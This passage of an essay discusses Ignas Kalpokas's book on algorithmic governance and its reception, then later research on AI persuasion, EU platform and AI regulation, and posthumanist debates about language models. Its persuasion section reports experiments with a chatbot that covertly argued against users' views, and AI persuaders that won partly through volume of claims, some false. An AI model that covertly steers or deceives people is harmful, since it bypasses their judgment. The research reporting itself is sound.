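His remedy is love, which he presents as a way of "restoring care" and repairing the balance. He is fairly cautious in his abstract, calling it "the closest thing to an emancipatory strategy available". Žekevičius reports a bolder version, in which universal love for people and their surroundings is the only way to resist the platforms' greater power, and perhaps the only truly radical act in a desensitised world (p. 113). Kalpokas also wants future programmers to write algorithms out of love rather than to optimise (pp. 114–115).

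Žekevičius doubts that private corporations would want to make such software unless someone found a way to make money from love and the other parts of human contact that are not yet pursued for profit. He suggests that the Vatican might be interested.

The joke is fair, but profit-seeking companies aren't the only ones who decide what software does. A council that pays for home care could require visits of at least half an hour, and the company would have to change its program even if nobody there loved the widow. Love might explain why the councillors bothered, but it doesn't specify how long a visit should be. An ordinary public contract could do that, which suggests that Kalpokas gives up on law and politics too early.

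### Reception

Palgrave published the book with endorsements, which are advertising and so weak evidence of how critical readers received it. On the publisher's page, Seda Mengü of Istanbul University found in the book "a premonition about a grim future" of observation and control, though Kalpokas himself warns against an overly dramatic tone. Maria Burczynska of the University of Wolverhampton recommended it to anyone who wants to learn how algorithms steer everyday life. On a bookseller's page, Matt York of University College Cork praised Kalpokas for identifying the need for a "post-anthropocentric politics". None of the three endorsements mentions pleasure or love.

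Žekevičius, of the Lithuanian Culture Research Institute, wrote what seems to be the only full review of the book up to 2021. It is four pages long, and its English title is *A Posthumanist Study of Algorithmic Control*. The review appeared in a journal published by Vytautas Magnus University, where Kalpokas taught, but Žekevičius still criticized the book openly. He thought the chapter on pleasure was probably its strongest and most distinctive part. He also admired Kalpokas for neither placing humans above other forms of life nor accepting that algorithms have taken over human life completely. He called the book the first fuller study of the subject in Lithuanian academia and a decent introduction for students and new researchers.

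His main complaint was that Kalpokas quotes so many people that it is often hard to tell how his own view differs from theirs, though he allowed this may partly be a matter of style. The introduction supports this complaint, since Kalpokas takes most of its main ideas from Chandler, McAfee and Brynjolfsson, Mau and Zuboff. The later chapters on pleasure and love seem to contain more of Kalpokas's own ideas.

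The researcher Tereza Østbø Kuldova interviewed Kalpokas in 2021 for the podcast of the Algorithmic Governance Research Network. Kalpokas was a member of the network, according to Žekevičius. Kuldova introduced the book as an account of the logic behind governments' management of the Covid-19 pandemic, with its real-time data, statistical models and changing rules. In her view, this kind of governance makes law less predictable and personalises it "much like a targeted commercial", giving some people access to things and denying it to others. She concluded that the result is short-term, expert-driven politics, "or rather the absence of politics proper".

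Kuldova extended Kalpokas's argument from private platforms, his main concern, to states. Her point about personalised law fits vaccine certificates, which let one customer into a restaurant and keep another out, better than pandemic lockdowns, which apply to nearly everybody. Politics was not absent either, because voters and parties in many countries argued fiercely about both. Her point about predictability is stronger. Lucy's basic requirements for the rule of law include rules that stay fairly constant and that people can know in advance. A restaurant owner whose opening hours depended on last week's infection figures could not plan very far ahead.

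## From 2021 to December 2026: Kalpokas's later work and the test of generative AI

Kalpokas wrote much of his next book, *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman* (2021), under the pandemic restrictions that Kuldova had read into *Algorithmic Governance*. He spent the spring lockdown of 2020 in Lakštučiai, a small Lithuanian village, where he taught online while looking after three small children and needed a working internet connection even to get food delivered. In the book's introduction, he takes this as a lesson in how little humans control. This lesson supports what he calls a flat ontology, the view that no kind of thing naturally ranks above the others.

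### Life as a beta version

The book's subtitle, *A Permanently Beta Life*, comes from software development. A beta version is a nearly finished program that a company gives outside users to find its faults. Kalpokas thinks people and their surroundings are now permanently in this condition, each testing and adjusting the other. Before a woman opens her news feed, software has built a model of her from her data and used it to test what to show her. She adjusts in return, and may post a different kind of photograph if the last one got few reactions.

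This changes Kalpokas's 2019 claim that datafication makes people predictable. In 2021 he writes that "both stability and predictable change are lacking", whatever promoters of data may promise, because every part of the arrangement keeps altering the others. Both claims can be true over different periods. A company may predict quite well what someone will click on this evening, which is all its advertising business needs, and have no idea how ten years of such evenings will change her.

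Kalpokas also replaces "assemblage" with "agglomeration", since an assemblage seems to need somebody who assembles it. The new word suits the lane beside the school, where nobody set out to bring the commuters, the program and the missing bollards together. It suits a ride-hailing company less well, because the company assembled its app, drivers and ratings for a purpose.

In *Towards an affective philosophy of the digital* (2021), Kalpokas returns to Spinoza, one of the two thinkers in his thesis. Spinoza held that only one substance exists, and that thought and physical extension are two of its attributes. On Kalpokas's reading, a person and her phone are therefore parts of the same thing, joined by affect, which is roughly the capacity to act on others and to be acted on. He locates agency in flows of affect, and concludes that today's mixtures of people and machines are a form of the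 embeddedness humans have always had, rather than an aberration.

That conclusion makes his 2019 complaint harder to state. He had accused the platform economy of upsetting the balance of human embeddedness, but if the result is as natural as any other, it isn't obvious what went wrong. *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman* even describes the loss of autonomy lamented by the media critic Neil Postman as the erosion of a self-mastery that was always an illusion. Kalpokas could reply that floods are natural too and people still build dykes against them, but someone would still have to judge which natural outcomes are bad.

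### "AI is always a decision"

The next book gives decisions a much larger role. In *Societies at an AI Crossroads*, Kalpokas and Kalpokienė (2025) object to the idea that technological progress follows a single inevitable path. "AI is always a decision," Kalpokas says in Vytautas Magnus University's announcement of the book, *A Book by VMU Researchers on Societies at an AI Crossroads*. After an opening chapter titled "A One-Way Street or Crossroads", the book compares the dominant view of the future with critical alternatives in education, heritage, creativity, work, war and the settlement of space. According to the book's description, talk of inevitability in each field hides assumptions about politics, money and values.

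Judging by that description, he has revised his remedy more than his diagnosis. He still distrusts efficiency most and offers care as the alternative, as he did in the manifesto on love. But in 2019 he also told a story of inevitability, though a gloomy one, when he claimed that nothing would soon be left outside digital platforms. He now presents the future as open and counts regulation among the choices societies have to make. This answers much of the complaint that he had given up on law and politics too early.

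It fits less well with the work of 2021. A decision needs someone to make it, and Kalpokas had chosen the word "agglomeration" because it implied less intention. The positions are compatible if people whom technology has shaped can still deliberate about it, just as people whom a language has shaped can still choose their words. But humans then have a role that a flat ontology doesn't explain, since phones and servers may affect how a society votes on AI but don't vote themselves.

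### Covert influence and open argument

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, three years after *Algorithmic Governance* was published. The software discussed in the book sorts, ranks and predicts. Generative AI also produces text and images, and it can hold a conversation, which gives researchers a new way to study influence. None of the researchers below set out to test Kalpokas's ideas, but their results bear on his claim that software steers people without their noticing.

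Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. The ratio was smaller on the underlying attitude scale, but still about tenfold (0.034 against 0.36 standard deviations).

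This result counts against the view that hidden influence must be stronger than open persuasion. It doesn't show that hidden influence is weak in general, since the chatbot had to wait for people to mention the policy and some may rarely have done so. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to an openly persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into one. Kalpokas might welcome this conclusion, since he had similarly argued, in discussing pleasure, that a platform has no power over people who don't want to use it.

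Once people do have such a conversation, the effect can be large. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which AI systems or human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in written chats. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

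The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters they had coached. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

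In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. So the AI changed behaviour as well as opinion, but most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in the other three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still detectable. They found no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the chat.

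One result counts against Kalpokas's emphasis on emotion. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. He can fairly answer that pleasure matters in his account because it keeps people from leaving, whereas these participants were paid to stay for the whole conversation, which had a median length of 14 minutes.

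Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, would distinguish all this from manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation gets around their judgment by deceiving them. The distinction is useful, but the people in Hackenburg's experiments were bad at inspecting what they were told. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

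It is also unclear how much of this happens outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. This absence is weaker evidence than a failed experiment would be, because covert campaigns are designed to be hard to see, but it should still lower estimates of how much such campaigns achieve.

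The larger difficulty in applying these studies to *Algorithmic Governance* is that they test the effects of arguments, while the book is mainly about how choices are arranged. Someone may book a hotel because it is first on the list without changing any of her opinions, and a survey of her attitudes would not detect that influence.

Andrew Guess and colleagues came closer to the book's subject in an experiment around the 2020 American election, which they reported in *Science* in 2023. For three months, they gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Ranking evidently holds people's attention, as Kalpokas thought. His inference that holding attention can also sway votes looks much less secure, at least over a few months and when only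 individual users' feeds are changed. He also did not foresee that software might have its largest measured effect on opinion by arguing openly.

### Public law reaches the ranking

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the makers of persuasive AI could gain power even if everyone had equal access to the technology, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. This resembles Kalpokas's worry about private companies writing the rules for everyone else. He doubted that law as traditionally understood could do much about this, but the European Union has tried since 2019.

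The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, directly regulates how feeds are ranked. Online platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use to choose what to show. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. The Act also forbids platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive users or seriously impair their ability to decide freely.

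So a viewer now has a legal right to an alternative that the company would not have offered her. But the law lets the platform keep the profiled feed as the default until she changes the setting, and most people probably never will. Private companies therefore still control the choice architecture.

The AI Act goes further. Since February 2025, it has banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposely manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

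These conditions exclude most of Kalpokas's subject, because the ban is aimed at extreme cases and he was writing about a great many small ones. A film service that fills the screen with its own productions may well get a viewer to watch something she would not otherwise have picked, but that is hardly significant harm. A company that ran the covert chatbot from the eight-week experiment as a product would be at greater risk of violating the ban, since it would be deceiving its users. A regulator would still have to show that the deception impaired their decisions and was likely to harm them, which would be difficult with an average shift of one point.

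Taxi drivers have gained more. Under the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give its reasons in writing, and the worker can ask for a review. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. A driver who turned down six trips because her child's school had called could then explain this to a person, which is much of what Diver asked for in 2019. The directive also regulates the companies that run the software, which is the approach Ződi and Bódig described.

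All these rules rely on the state to keep companies in check. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha is more worried about the state itself governing by software. In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on European public authorities, Smuha (2024) describes a danger she calls "algorithmic rule by law". Under rule by law, as opposed to the rule of law, those in power use law merely as an instrument.

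The danger begins when an authority turns a statute into code. A benefits law may contain a phrase such as "reasonable efforts to find work", which officials interpret case by case. A programmer has to turn it into something a computer can count, such as ten applications a month, and this interpretation then applies to everybody. Officials lose the discretion to make exceptions, and claimants may never learn that anyone interpreted the law. Smuha adds that even a well-meaning government may build a system that its successor can easily abuse. She thinks governments should take the possibility of harm seriously, though she doesn't think every use of algorithms by public authorities is harmful.

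She finds the AI Act inadequate here. It imposes largely the same duties on public and private providers, although only public authorities apply democratically adopted laws to citizens. It also aims to harmonise the rules across the EU, which seems to prevent individual countries from adding stronger protection. And it does not address the practice of treating people according to what they might do, based on loose correlations with similar profiles. Kalpokas had raised that problem when discussing crime prevention.

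His claim about private rule has therefore held up in part. Companies still write the first version of the rules and set the defaults, but his doubt that ordinary law could reach them now looks too strong. He also gave much less thought to states that want to use the same tools. Giving governments more control over algorithms helps the driver, but it won't help the benefits claimant unless something also controls the government.

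### When the software writes back

Kalpokas's third claim, that agency belongs to people and machines together, has had an odd history since 2022. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to produce new text. They might seem ideal evidence for posthumanism, since it was assumed that only humans could write.

Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024), in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, read them in this way. They describe a language model as an assemblage that includes its developers, moderators and users, its training data, and the servers, electricity and cooling water that keep it running. Intelligence and meaning arise from the connections among these parts. Using a chatbot also changes the user, so she is not a fully formed author who merely picks up a tool.

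Their main opponent is the linguist Emily Bender, who helped popularise the term "stochastic parrots" for language models. For Bender, understanding a sentence means grasping what the speaker meant by it, which requires connecting the words to things outside language, and a model has only the words. People imagine a mind behind its fluent answers, and Bender fears that if they blur the line between humans and machines, they will start to treat other humans as less than fully human. Celis Bueno and Markelj object that Bender's position still places humans above everything else. They cite the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who says it treats human cognition as the only kind that counts.

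Bender's critics may be right about cognition without refuting her main point. One can accept that thousands of people and machines contributed to a sentence and still hold that nobody meant it. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, it is as unclear who should pay as it was after the accident in the lane. Celis Bueno and Markelj partly recognise this. They insist that a posthumanist critique must account for unequal power, and they criticise calls for regulation that treat the technology as a passive instrument. They want regulation to cover both the model and the social arrangements around it.

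Other posthumanists are less patient. *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025) calls for resistance to monopolies and to the centralisation of technological power, and treats regulating general AI systems as urgent. Posthumanism evidently doesn't require a hands-off policy, but it isn't the source of these demands either, since many humanists would support them too.

More awkwardly for posthumanists, generative AI may strengthen the human-centred view they hoped it would weaken. *Humanism strikes back?* (2025) criticises their early enthusiasm for AI as a challenge to humanist ideas. It distinguishes technical development without human supervision from the agency that posthumanists find in matter generally, and warns that those who confuse the two may end up promoting technologies that expand human-centred thinking. A river that carves a valley, for example, has effects nobody intended, and no one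 mistakes it for a person. But a chatbot answers in the first person, in prose it learned from humans, and its users readily treat it as one of themselves, which brings something that sounds human into the centre without moving humans out of it.

The same confusion could have legal consequences. The sociologist Mark Carrigan suggests in a blog post, *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation*, that posthumanist ideas may unintentionally support claims that language models should count as legal persons. He wants to reject such claims without falling back on a humanism that defines people by their individual abilities, because that definition has to be narrowed each time a machine acquires another ability. He is drawn to the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati's "relational humanism", which starts from relations, as Kalpokas does, but still treats the human as what is worth defending.

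Kalpokas's refusal to call algorithms masters of human life still seems sound, as does his view that people and software produce many results jointly. His suggestion that nonhuman agents could stand "on par" with humans has aged less well. In 2019 it challenged human vanity, but now that companies sell software that talks like a person, it might also let them treat a model as an agent in its own right and blame it when things go wrong.

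The idea of choice architecture is also harder to apply to the newest systems, because they can leave the user with no options to choose between. Yeung's searcher could scroll past the paid listings, but someone who asks a chatbot which hotel to book may get only one recommendation. If she uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, it can also make the booking. Kalpokas worried about options arranged to steer people, but this traveller sees no options, having left the choice of hotel to the agent.
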